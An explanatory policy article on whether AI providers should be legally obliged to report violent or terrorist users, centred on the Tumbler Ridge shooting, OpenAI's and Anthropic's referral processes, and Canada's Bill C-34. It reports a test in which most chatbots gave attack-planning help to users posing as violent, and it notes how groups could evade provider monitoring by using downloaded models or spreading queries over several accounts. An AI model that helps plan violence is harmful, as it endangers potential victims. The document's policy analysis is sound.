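# Should AI providers be legally required to report suspected terrorist use?

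## What a reporting duty is and why it came up in 2026

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about a person or an event without being asked. Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material they find on their systems. In most countries, no such law covers AI providers, the companies that run AI models as a service and can see at least part of what users ask of them. Some providers voluntarily report dangerous users to the police, and this kind of report is called a referral. Whether the law should make these reports compulsory became a political question in February 2026, after a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge by a teenager whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had closed eight months earlier.

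### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then drove to her former secondary school, killed five pupils and an education assistant, and shot herself as police closed in. Another 27 people needed treatment for injuries. The attack at the school was Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989.

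In June 2025, OpenAI's automated abuse-detection system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person later suspected of a mass shooting. The company labelled the problem "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees read the conversations, and some of them saw signs of an imminent risk to others and recommended calling the Canadian police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which follows reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed the account and kept the conversations, but told nobody outside the company.

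Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter on 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. She wrote that human reviewers found the account had broken OpenAI's rules, but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for going to the police. She did not mention a disagreement among the staff. Outsiders had little means of judging who read the conversations correctly, because OpenAI had not made them public. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones described what it said were some of the exchanges, and British Columbia's attorney general said the article shocked her. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the magazine did not describe its sources.

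The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered her second account only after the police had released the attacker's name, and that it then gave them the account. A ban without a referral can therefore leave everyone knowing less than before. For part of the eight months before the attack, the only organisation that had noticed the warning signs had lost track of her.

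The police knew a good deal that OpenAI did not. According to the law professor Robert Diab in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, officers had answered several mental-health calls at the home, doctors had hospitalised her against her will more than once, and the police had seized guns from the household and then returned them when their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, petitioned for them. Officers last visited in the spring of 2025, shortly before OpenAI's reviewers read her conversations. Diab takes this history as a reason to doubt that one more report would have changed much. It also supports the opposite reading, because the police knew about the guns and the psychiatric history, OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios, and nobody knew all of it.

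How much a referral could have achieved depends partly on the history of the guns, which is disputed. A relative has said that the police returned them roughly a month before the attack. If that is right, a referral made in June 2025 would have been on file while the police were handling the owner's petition, which is probably when it would have mattered most. But the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, said in February that it had never held the main weapon used at the school. An FBI complaint suggests otherwise, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026), and so does a later filing that Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* covered in November.

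Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". By then O'Leary had told the Canadian government that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria and would now report the same account. The Next Web objected that OpenAI made this promise voluntarily and can withdraw it. Families of the victims and the province have since sued the company, and the argument over a legal duty is now about a federal bill, C-34.

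A second shooting increased the political pressure, though it supports the argument for a reporting duty less well. A gunman killed two people and wounded others at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting*, ChatGPT had answered the gunman's questions about firearms and the campus, the last of them minutes before the shooting. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. His case concerns the chatbot's answers. Staff could hardly have reviewed an alert and called the police within minutes, whereas in Tumbler Ridge there were eight months in which to do so.

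### What a duty consists of, and what it is not

Every reporting duty has a trigger, the condition that makes a report due, and a receiving authority, the public body the report goes to. The choice of trigger decides most cases. If the trigger were suspicion, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report in June 2025, since a dozen employees were suspicious enough to debate calling the police. If the trigger were an imminent threat to life, OpenAI might not have had to report, because it says it saw no imminent planning. Politicians who say the law should have forced OpenAI to act therefore still need to specify the trigger.

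People often run reporting duties together with four other obligations.

When police ask a company for data, they already have a suspect or at least a lead, and they usually need a court's permission. A reporting duty requires the company to go to the police first, about someone they may never have heard of. Canada's government has proposed "lawful access" legislation that would help police obtain online data from foreign companies. As The Next Web points out, the proposal would not require an AI company to report anything unasked, so it would have made no difference in June 2025, when police had no reason to ask.

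Removing content or closing an account stops the use of a service but does not alert the authorities. On a social network, removal at least takes a dangerous post away from its audience, but a chatbot conversation has no audience to protect, and the user keeps whatever the chatbot has already provided. OpenAI promptly did the equivalent of removal in this case.

In AI safety laws, "reporting" can also mean reporting failures of the model itself. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify regulators of serious incidents. These reports describe the product, usually after the harm has occurred. They need not name any user, and a model can fail badly without any user having done anything wrong.

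Warning a potential victim is different from reporting a threat to the police. In the best-known case, a patient in California told a university therapist in 1969 that he meant to kill a young woman. The therapist informed the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody told the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. An AI provider could seldom give such a warning, because a user who describes violence may not name a target. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its criteria partly because users may leave out the target, the means and the timing.

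### From single attackers to organised violence

In both shootings one person pulled the trigger. The day after the Tumbler Ridge attack, the RCMP said it believed the shooter had acted alone, but in October 2026 US prosecutors charged James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state, with conspiracy to murder. The FBI alleges that Bryant gave the shooter advice and money, and encouraged the murders when he could have alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged over alleged role in Tumbler Ridge attack* (2026). *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court* (Owen, 2026) reports that Bryant has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial on 21 December.

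The FBI says the pair made their preparations in private messages on Discord, a chat platform, from November 2025 onwards, five months after OpenAI closed the first account. If that is right, a referral in June could have passed on disturbing fantasies but probably no plan, because the pair made their plan later and on another company's servers.

Reporting is a harder question for organisations, which have members, money, a cause and often a territory, than for a troubled teenager, even one with an online accomplice. An organisation's members may use a chatbot for work that looks harmless line by line, such as translating a statement or editing a video. They may live in several countries, so no single police force is the obvious one to tell. Some organisations are at war with the government that would receive the report. A group with modest technical skill can also download an AI model and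 run it on its own computers, where no provider can see how it is used.

### Evidence of terrorist use of AI

Public evidence that terrorist groups use AI is much weaker than the political statements about it. In June 2026 Rick Scott, a US senator, introduced a bill that would have the Department of Homeland Security assess the threat every year. The accompanying press release, *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (Office of Sen. Rick Scott, 2026), cites a 2025 House committee finding that terrorist groups use generative AI to make convincing propaganda videos that fabricate events and sway potential recruits. It adds that Islamic State and al-Qaeda have held AI "workshops" for their members. August Pfluger, who introduced the House version of the bill, says that groups are also using AI to recruit, train and incite attacks in the United States.

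These claims come from politicians promoting a bill, and the release includes no cases or numbers to support them. The claim about propaganda is still easy to believe, because propaganda is meant to be public and is cheap to make with ordinary tools. The claim about translation has some support from outside government. The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism reported in 2023 that an Islamic State supporter claimed to have used AI to transcribe and translate the group's material, but that is one user's boast from three years ago. According to the release, the videos are meant to help with recruitment, but it includes no evidence that they have won anyone over. The bill would require a public assessment every year, which suggests that its sponsors do not think they have an adequate one now.

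Evidence on attack planning is stronger, and nearly all of it concerns individuals. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes several cases. Investigators found that the man behind an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months using a chatbot to work on a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three female classmates in May 2025. Researchers at the Global Network on Extremism and Technology compared the attack with other misogynist violence. In the same month, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the blast. The FBI called it terrorism, and US prosecutors said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. They charged another man with supplying him with chemicals, so this case comes closest of the three to a joint plot, but it involved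 two people who shared an ideology, far short of an armed group.

Security Management also describes an experiment in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots while posing as users interested in violence. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues, and the prompts contained warning signs such as racist language. Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of cases. The experiment is good evidence that the chatbots' refusals were unreliable at the time, but it does not show how often real attackers ask for help, or whether the answers gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere. The companies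 also change their models every few months, so the percentages date quickly.

None of these sources describes an organised group planning an attack through a commercial chatbot, though classified files or a provider's own records may contain such a case. Judging by the public evidence, a duty aimed at terrorist groups would mostly produce reports of propaganda, which is speech, and of ordinary office work that supports the group, and only rarely of a plot.

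### Who counts as a terrorist

A law that requires companies to report terrorists has to define who counts as one, and states do not agree. Members of the United Nations have negotiated a general convention against terrorism for more than two decades without settling a definition. They disagree mainly about whether the definition should cover people who fight a foreign occupation and whether it should cover the armed forces of states.

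Countries define terrorism differently, and the differences matter most in wartime. The main definition in Canada's Criminal Code requires a political, religious or ideological purpose and an intention to intimidate the public or compel someone to act. It exempts acts in an armed conflict that comply with international law. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 has no such exemption, and in 2013 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that it covers insurgents who attack a state's armed forces. The definition that the US State Department uses for its annual terrorism reports applies only to violence against noncombatants. So a rebel who ambushes an army patrol is a terrorist under British law, may not be one under Canadian law, and falls outside the State Department's definition. An AI provider with users in all three countries would get a different result under each definition for the same conversation.

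The RCMP has not announced a motive for the Tumbler Ridge attack, which started the debate. Unless a motive emerges that would make the killings terrorism under Canadian law, a reporting duty confined to terrorism would not have covered them.

Governments also keep lists of banned groups. A company can search for a listed name, but the lists differ between countries and change with politics as well as with the groups' conduct. The United States has treated the whole of Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and armed movement, as a terrorist organisation since 1997, while the European Union listed only its military wing in 2013. The United States revoked its designation of the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in July 2025, some months after the group had led the overthrow of Syria's government and its leader had become president. Russia suspended its ban on the Taliban in April 2025, more than three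 years after they took over Afghanistan. A provider might therefore have to report someone as a suspected terrorist who, within months, is working for a government. Some states also list their political opponents, and a provider that relied on such a list would be reporting those opponents to the state.

### The case for a duty and the main doubts

The best argument for a duty comes from OpenAI's own conduct. It had built a detection system that worked, and trained staff had read the conversations and disagreed. The final decision then fell to executives who answered to no outside standard and whose company had commercial reasons to avoid both a scandal and a reputation for informing on its customers. A legal duty would take that decision away from executives and bind careless providers as well as careful ones. It would also let the police combine what a provider has seen with what they already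 know, which a provider can't do by itself. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted by Owen (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Nobody can establish that now, but the call would have taken little effort. Reporting could do even more good against organised groups, since a plot with several members leaves more traces and may threaten more lives.

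Diab mainly doubts that a provider can know which users are dangerous. People ask chatbots to help with crime novels and games, or simply vent, and a company sees only fragments of language without the history that threat assessors rely on. He argues that if companies are punished for not reporting, they will report anything ambiguous, which would flood the police with false alarms and teach users that a private conversation may lead to a police visit. He does not think a triage body that sorted reports before they reached the police would solve this, because companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations. He would prefer that governments negotiate voluntary standards with providers and put more into mental-health care. His argument is stronger against a general duty to search for threats than against a duty to report in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the scanning had already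 happened and the alert had already reached human readers. Organised violence raises a further doubt that he does not discuss, because a report on a suspected member of an armed group may go to the government that is fighting the group, whereas the Canadian teenager's conversations would have gone to a police force that answers to courts and a parliament.

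## How AI providers detect violent users and refer them to police

AI providers publish little about how they decide to call the police. OpenAI has explained more since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the main public description is its late April post, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The post is the company's own account of how the process should work, so it doesn't show how often staff depart from it.

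### One conversation, from detection to referral

If a man tells ChatGPT over several evenings how much he hates his former colleagues, and then asks what time their office fills up in the morning, the chatbot does not report him. OpenAI trains it to refuse to help plan violence, but to answer neutral questions about violence from people such as students or journalists.

Separate software scans what users type and how they behave. OpenAI lists several tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless"), reasoning models that can consider a passage at more length, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. The man's question about the office would look innocent on its own. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and has worked to help ChatGPT recognise warning signs that build up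 over a long conversation or across several.

If the software flags a user, a trained reviewer reads the exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, decide the user has broken the rules, or pass the case up for closer examination. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, and may ban the user's other accounts and try to stop him opening new ones, though he can appeal.

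Most cases are not referred to police. OpenAI says it handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user. If it handled the man's case this way, he would learn that OpenAI had noticed him, but the police would not be told.

Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply and rate the overall risk using "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with the difficult ones. If the staff conclude that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The company sets a lower bar for closing an account, and the Tumbler Ridge account met only that one.

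OpenAI also has responses that don't involve the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and that it might pause the account if this happened several times. These measures may calm some users, but they can't always replace a police referral, because the person in danger may be a relative, as in Tumbler Ridge.

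### How the criteria changed

In June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning". The company now asks whether there is an "imminent and credible risk", which lets reviewers judge what a person may do next without finding evidence of planning in the text. Under the current criteria, OpenAI can refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack. A series of violent scenarios involving guns that mentioned no school or date could meet the new criteria but not the old ones. OpenAI has not published either set of criteria in full, so practice may have changed less than the wording suggests, but O'Leary told the Canadian government that the result in this case would now be different.

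The new test is still awkward to apply. The risk must be imminent, but the user need not have mentioned the timing, so the experts must infer it from signs such as agitation or a recent weapon purchase. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible. This flexibility lets reviewers refer vaguer cases, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that OpenAI has broken its own standard.

O'Leary's dates suggest that work on the looser criteria started before the shooting, although people often describe them as a response to it. Sixteen days after the attack, she wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago". If so, the company was already rethinking its threshold while it had the attacker's closed account in its records. She did not mention any review of accounts closed under the older criteria. Such a review might have found the attacker's in time. Lawmakers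 who write a reporting duty will have to decide whether it covers only new alerts or also old cases that a provider has reason to reconsider.

She also promised that the company would give the Canadian police a direct contact and periodically review the thresholds in the automated systems. The review may matter more, because those thresholds determine which conversations a human reads.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

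OpenAI said in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, posted on 30 October 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of the year, or about two a day, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. O'Leary described the service as having hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI's referral total is hard to interpret without more detail. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest or a charge, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without earlier totals, outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria have produced more referrals. OpenAI also gave no error rates. It could not easily count the dangerous users it missed, but it could count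 the people it banned for violence and did not refer, a group that included the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence of success. One concerned a man in Brazil accused of planning to kill his son and attack police officers, and the other a cyberstalking case in Florida. Rijo describes no sign of an organised group in either case. OpenAI picked these two cases from more than 200, so they are weak evidence for a general claim about disrupting plots, though the claim may be true.

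OpenAI already publishes related counts. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, in the first half of 2026 it received 620 government requests for data other than the content of conversations, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. It also sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US channel for reports of child sexual exploitation. The periods differ, but OpenAI made at least seven times as many referrals in one quarter as it received emergency requests in the half-year before. It seems to contact police about violence that may be imminent far more often than they contact it.

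OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but did not commit to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. OpenAI will decide which findings are meaningful. Under a legal duty, a regulator could specify which figures the company must publish.

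### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, made two referrals in 2026 that became public in some detail. The people it reported gave similar explanations.

The first case was in San Francisco in August. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it, drawing on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic reported him to the city's police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. The company told officers that he meant to kill its employees. He told the Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson described the episode as its safeguards process "working as intended".

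In the second case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, 26 September, that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and at 1:07 the next morning that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, as summarised in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's system, which monitors conversations for key phrases and threatening content, passed her messages to human reviewers because they were so severe, and the reviewers' team informed the authorities. Lee County deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". By 30 September she faced a felony charge, which carries a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger,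 2026).

The charge is under a Florida statute that makes it a crime to send a written threat of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The referred messages are therefore the alleged offence, not just possible evidence of a plot, and prosecutors need not prove that she planned to carry anything out. The statute applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so a court may have to decide whether it covers a message to a chatbot that only the provider's reviewers are likely to see.

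Neither case shows whether the referral prevented violence. A joke or a diary entry can look exactly like a threat, and someone who meant the threat would have every reason to claim afterwards that it was a joke or a diary entry. An arrest does not prove that the user intended violence either, especially under a law that punishes the words themselves. In San Francisco, more than three days passed between the message and the call, over a weekend, although the user claimed to have a rifle and a named target. A referral that slow can interrupt a plan that takes days or weeks to carry out, but it could not have stopped an attack the same evening.

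The San Francisco case is a poor guide to how Anthropic treats other threats, because the company was reporting a threat against its own staff, as almost any employer would. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), Anthropic filed at least nine police reports during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave police identifying information about the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. The Florida threat was aimed at somebody else, so Anthropic must have made at least six referrals over conversations in 2026. Anthropic has not published a total, so this minimum can't be compared with OpenAI's figure. The referrals suggest, however, that Anthropic accepts a weaker threat as grounds for a report when it is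 the target.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic has published the conditions under which it may give data to the police, but it has not published a threshold at which it will do so. Under the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, it may share personal data if it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The harm does not have to be imminent. Its policy on government requests has a narrower exception for emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death". A threat to burn down an empty warehouse next month could meet the privacy policy's condition but fall outside the emergency exception.

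Brinsa complains that each step in the Anthropic cases was a governance decision, and that Anthropic has not explained who makes these decisions, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that reviewers decide not to report. He cites a November 2026 paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *AI Accomplices?* examines what three chatbot developers, Anthropic, Baidu and Meta, say publicly about how they handle violent content. A study of public documents can show where a company has made no public commitment but not how its reviewers behave, so a company with a careful private procedure may look worse than one with a well-written web page.

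Baidu, Meta and Google differ in what they could report and to whom. Baidu, the Chinese company behind the ERNIE chatbot, is already obliged by national rules from 2023 to report users' illegal activity to the authorities, as are other providers of generative AI in China. Meta can see at least some conversations with the assistant inside its own apps, but it has also released models for anyone to download, and it cannot see how people use those copies. It has long stated in its rules for Facebook and Instagram that it works with the police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. Google, which runs the Gemini chatbot, has long had a policy that it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta and Google wrote those rules with posts, email and search in mind, and neither company's rules describe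 a sequence of reviews like OpenAI's.

### What a provider cannot see

A provider can only refer what passes through its own systems, and a good deal of AI use does not.

The largest gap concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it. Conversations then stay on the user's computer, and there is no account to flag or close. A company that rents out computers may run the same model for customers and could in principle monitor them, but it may know little about the model and have no staff to review alerts. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, including one that helps developers check content for safety. It encourages developers who use its teen safety policies with that model to add their own monitoring systems, but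 it has no way of knowing whether they do.

Many companies build products on a provider's model and send it their users' messages through a programming interface. The provider may know only the company's account, so it may have no name to give the police even when a message is alarming. Some of these companies also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store messages or answers after it has responded. Automated checks can still run while the model is answering, but a reviewer who opens the case later will have no conversation to read, and OpenAI's process depends on reading the alert in context. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want zero data retention, so a legal duty that abolished it would harm people who pose no danger.

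Users can have more than one account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. A provider can look for a reused phone number, payment card or device, but a careful person can change all of them. Someone banned by OpenAI can also move to Claude or Gemini, whose reviewers would not have the earlier history. Unless providers share information about banned users, each may see too little to act on, but sharing it would give every company a file on people who have not been charged with anything.

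### What this means for organised groups

Public evidence about referrals concerns individuals, most of whom typed an explicit threat under an account that could be traced to them. An organised group can avoid exposing itself this way by having one member run a downloaded model, or by spreading its questions over several accounts so that none looks alarming. Police should therefore expect referrals to be mostly about impulsive or distressed people rather than disciplined ones.

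Much of what armed groups seem to want from AI, such as translation, would not meet OpenAI's standard of imminent risk, even if the reviewer knew which group the user belonged to. The company has other methods that are better suited to this kind of use. Hash matching can recognise a known propaganda file, and since 2024 the company has published reports on networks of linked accounts that it closed for covert influence campaigns and fraud. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom listed another report in October 2026, on "false front" operations. Providers could use such methods against armed groups, but they would need reviewers who know the groups' languages and symbols and can tell a member from a journalist or researcher handling the same video.

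A duty to report suspected terrorists would require much more than making today's referrals compulsory. If it applied only to what providers already know, it would produce few reports about organised groups, because providers mostly look for signs of violence. If providers also had to search for signs of membership or support, the duty would affect many more innocent users, and the most careful groups could still switch to a downloaded model, which is good enough for translation and editing. Some supporters and recruits will keep using ordinary chatbots for convenience. Police have often reached a disciplined group through one careless member, so reports about supporters and recruits could be useful even if the leaders never open an account.

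## Proposals for a legal duty on AI providers

OpenAI and Anthropic report users to the police under policies they wrote and can revise at any time. Politicians and legal scholars have proposed four ways to change that. The weakest would require providers to publish their policies, and the strongest would require them to notify the police, with penalties if they did not.

| Design | Trigger | Who receives the information | Penalty |
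|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the policy | None; the provider discloses its own | A regulator and the public | Fines for failing to disclose |
| Duty to protect | The provider knew, or should have known, that a user was dangerous | The potential victim, the police or both | Damages in a lawsuit |
| Report to a triage body | Concerning activity, not yet defined | Independent threat assessors | Not yet specified |
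| Report to the police | Suspicion or an imminent threat, depending on the proposal | The police | Probably fines |

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. Most of the bill concerns children and social media, but it also covers large chatbot services. It would require each chatbot operator to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada.

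Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the operator's plan must describe its "criteria and processes, if any" for notifying the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The operator must also disclose how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It must publish the plan, but without the circumstances or anything else about a notification that could harm a criminal investigation. Only the Commission would learn what OpenAI's referrals were about, but the public would learn how many the company made and, in most cases, to whom, which is more than it discloses now.

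Operators may also leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the published version. A provider could argue that its detailed criteria fall under this exemption, since a user who knew them could word a request to stay just below the threshold. OpenAI might then give its "structured criteria" to the Commission without publishing them.

Because of the words "if any", an operator with no criteria could comply by disclosing that it has none. The Commission could impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for a breach of the Act or its regulations. A court could fine an operator that defied one of the Commission's orders up to C$20 million or 5 percent. But a provider that never called the police would face no penalty if it disclosed this accurately. The bill lets a company's employees complain to the Commission in confidence,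 but only about the company's duties under the Act. This might have appealed to the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the RCMP, but calling the police is not one of those duties.

The bill also requires the Commission, after consulting the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner, to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover the same "reasonable grounds to suspect" cases. The danger would not have to be imminent, so the Tumbler Ridge account would probably have qualified. Operators could ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, but a judge hearing a negligence case might treat them as evidence of what a careful company does.

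The second clause lets the Commission make regulations on what operators must do when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and its wording is broad enough to include calling the police. A future Commission could try to use it to create a reporting duty without returning to Parliament, although a court might object that the bill leaves that question to a later review.

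The minister must start this review within three years of the clause taking effect, with further reviews every five years. The report must assess, after consultation with the RCMP, how well the operators' own measures work, and recommend whether to impose a duty to notify. The government has up to a year after finishing the review to present the report. The cabinet decides when the law takes effect, and if it took effect in mid-2027, the recommendation might not arrive until 2031 or later.

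The bill also requires a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. An Epoch Times article on the privacy risks of C-34 objects that the bill gives no guidance on which services are appropriate, so they could include the RCMP. That is possible, but the clause leaves the user to make contact and does not require the provider to hand over any information. Because contact is left to the user, the clause would do little about someone who has made up their mind.

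In early December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so its version will probably prevail. The arguments in committee have mostly been about the age limit and the definition of online hate. Outside the committee, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

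Others want the law to go further. In late September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Four days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was not clear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

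### The case for stopping at transparency

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made the main argument for this approach before the bill existed. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he does not object to regulators' usual concern with what chatbots tell users. But a reporting duty concerns what users tell chatbots, so it pushes companies to watch their customers. If the threshold is too low, people could face police investigations over things they wrote in private. Technology companies also carry nearly everything else people write, including emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, and Geist expects the same standard to spread to all of it.

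Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have done more good than a ban. He would still judge OpenAI by its processes and by whether it followed them. He is troubled that the AI minister had to summon executives to Ottawa to find out what those processes were. He wants companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and to publish yearly totals of the cases they refer to the authorities. When the government introduced C-34, Geist's *Everything All At Once* praised the bill for leaving out mandatory police reports despite pressure to include them. It criticised much of the rest, including the age limit and penalties about half as large as those in an earlier bill.

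However, publishing OpenAI's referral policy would probably not have changed its decision in June 2025. The policy was to refer users to the police if they showed credible and imminent planning. OpenAI's leaders concluded that this user had not, and closed the account. By OpenAI's description, it followed its process, so it would have passed Geist's test without alerting the police.

Publishing the policy could have helped earlier, if the RCMP or a regulator had read it and objected that the threshold was too high. OpenAI announced looser criteria within weeks of the shooting, which is some evidence that exposure works. But by then eight people had died and ministers had threatened to regulate, and a line in a yearly safety plan would put far less pressure on a company.

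Geist's fear that the duty will spread is harder to answer. C-34 excludes private messages on social networks, which suggests that legislators can limit the duty when they want to. But the bill covers what a person confides to ChatGPT and not what they confide to a friend over Discord, although they may think of both conversations as private. A government under pressure after another attack might remove this inconsistency by extending the bill to private messages.

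Geist's position is also closer to a legal duty than his title suggests. If companies' published standards turn out to be too strict, he would have the government develop uniform requirements that better balance safety and privacy. A supporter of a narrow duty could agree and reply that the standard that failed in Tumbler Ridge is already known.

### Suing a provider that stays silent

Courts could create a duty without legislation by ruling that a provider was negligent when it did nothing about a dangerous user. American courts have imposed such a duty on therapists, beginning with the Tarasoff ruling of 1976. The duty of reasonable care applies when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, so a therapist can be liable for missing a danger that a competent colleague would have seen.

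California wrote the principle into statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, the law has called it a duty to protect, which a therapist meets by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. State laws still differ half a century after the *Tarasoff* ruling. According to Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, 29 of the 50 US states impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 allow therapists to break confidentiality but do not require it, and four have no such rule.

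Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for extending the Tarasoff duty to AI companies. The Tarasoff court relied on the therapist's special knowledge of the danger and particular responsibility for the person who posed it. A provider whose staff have read a user's violent conversations has that knowledge, and arguably that responsibility. Lior thinks the extension may be easier to justify than the original rule, because therapists owe their patients strict confidentiality and chatbot companies promise their users much less. That reasoning would no longer hold if legislators gave chatbot conversations stronger protection, as many privacy advocates want.

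She also sees a practical advantage for plaintiffs. Many lawsuits over chatbots treat the chatbot as a defective product, which leads to difficult arguments about whether software is a product and why a model gave a particular answer. A negligence claim would depend on what the company's staff knew and what they did about it, which a court can establish from emails and witnesses.

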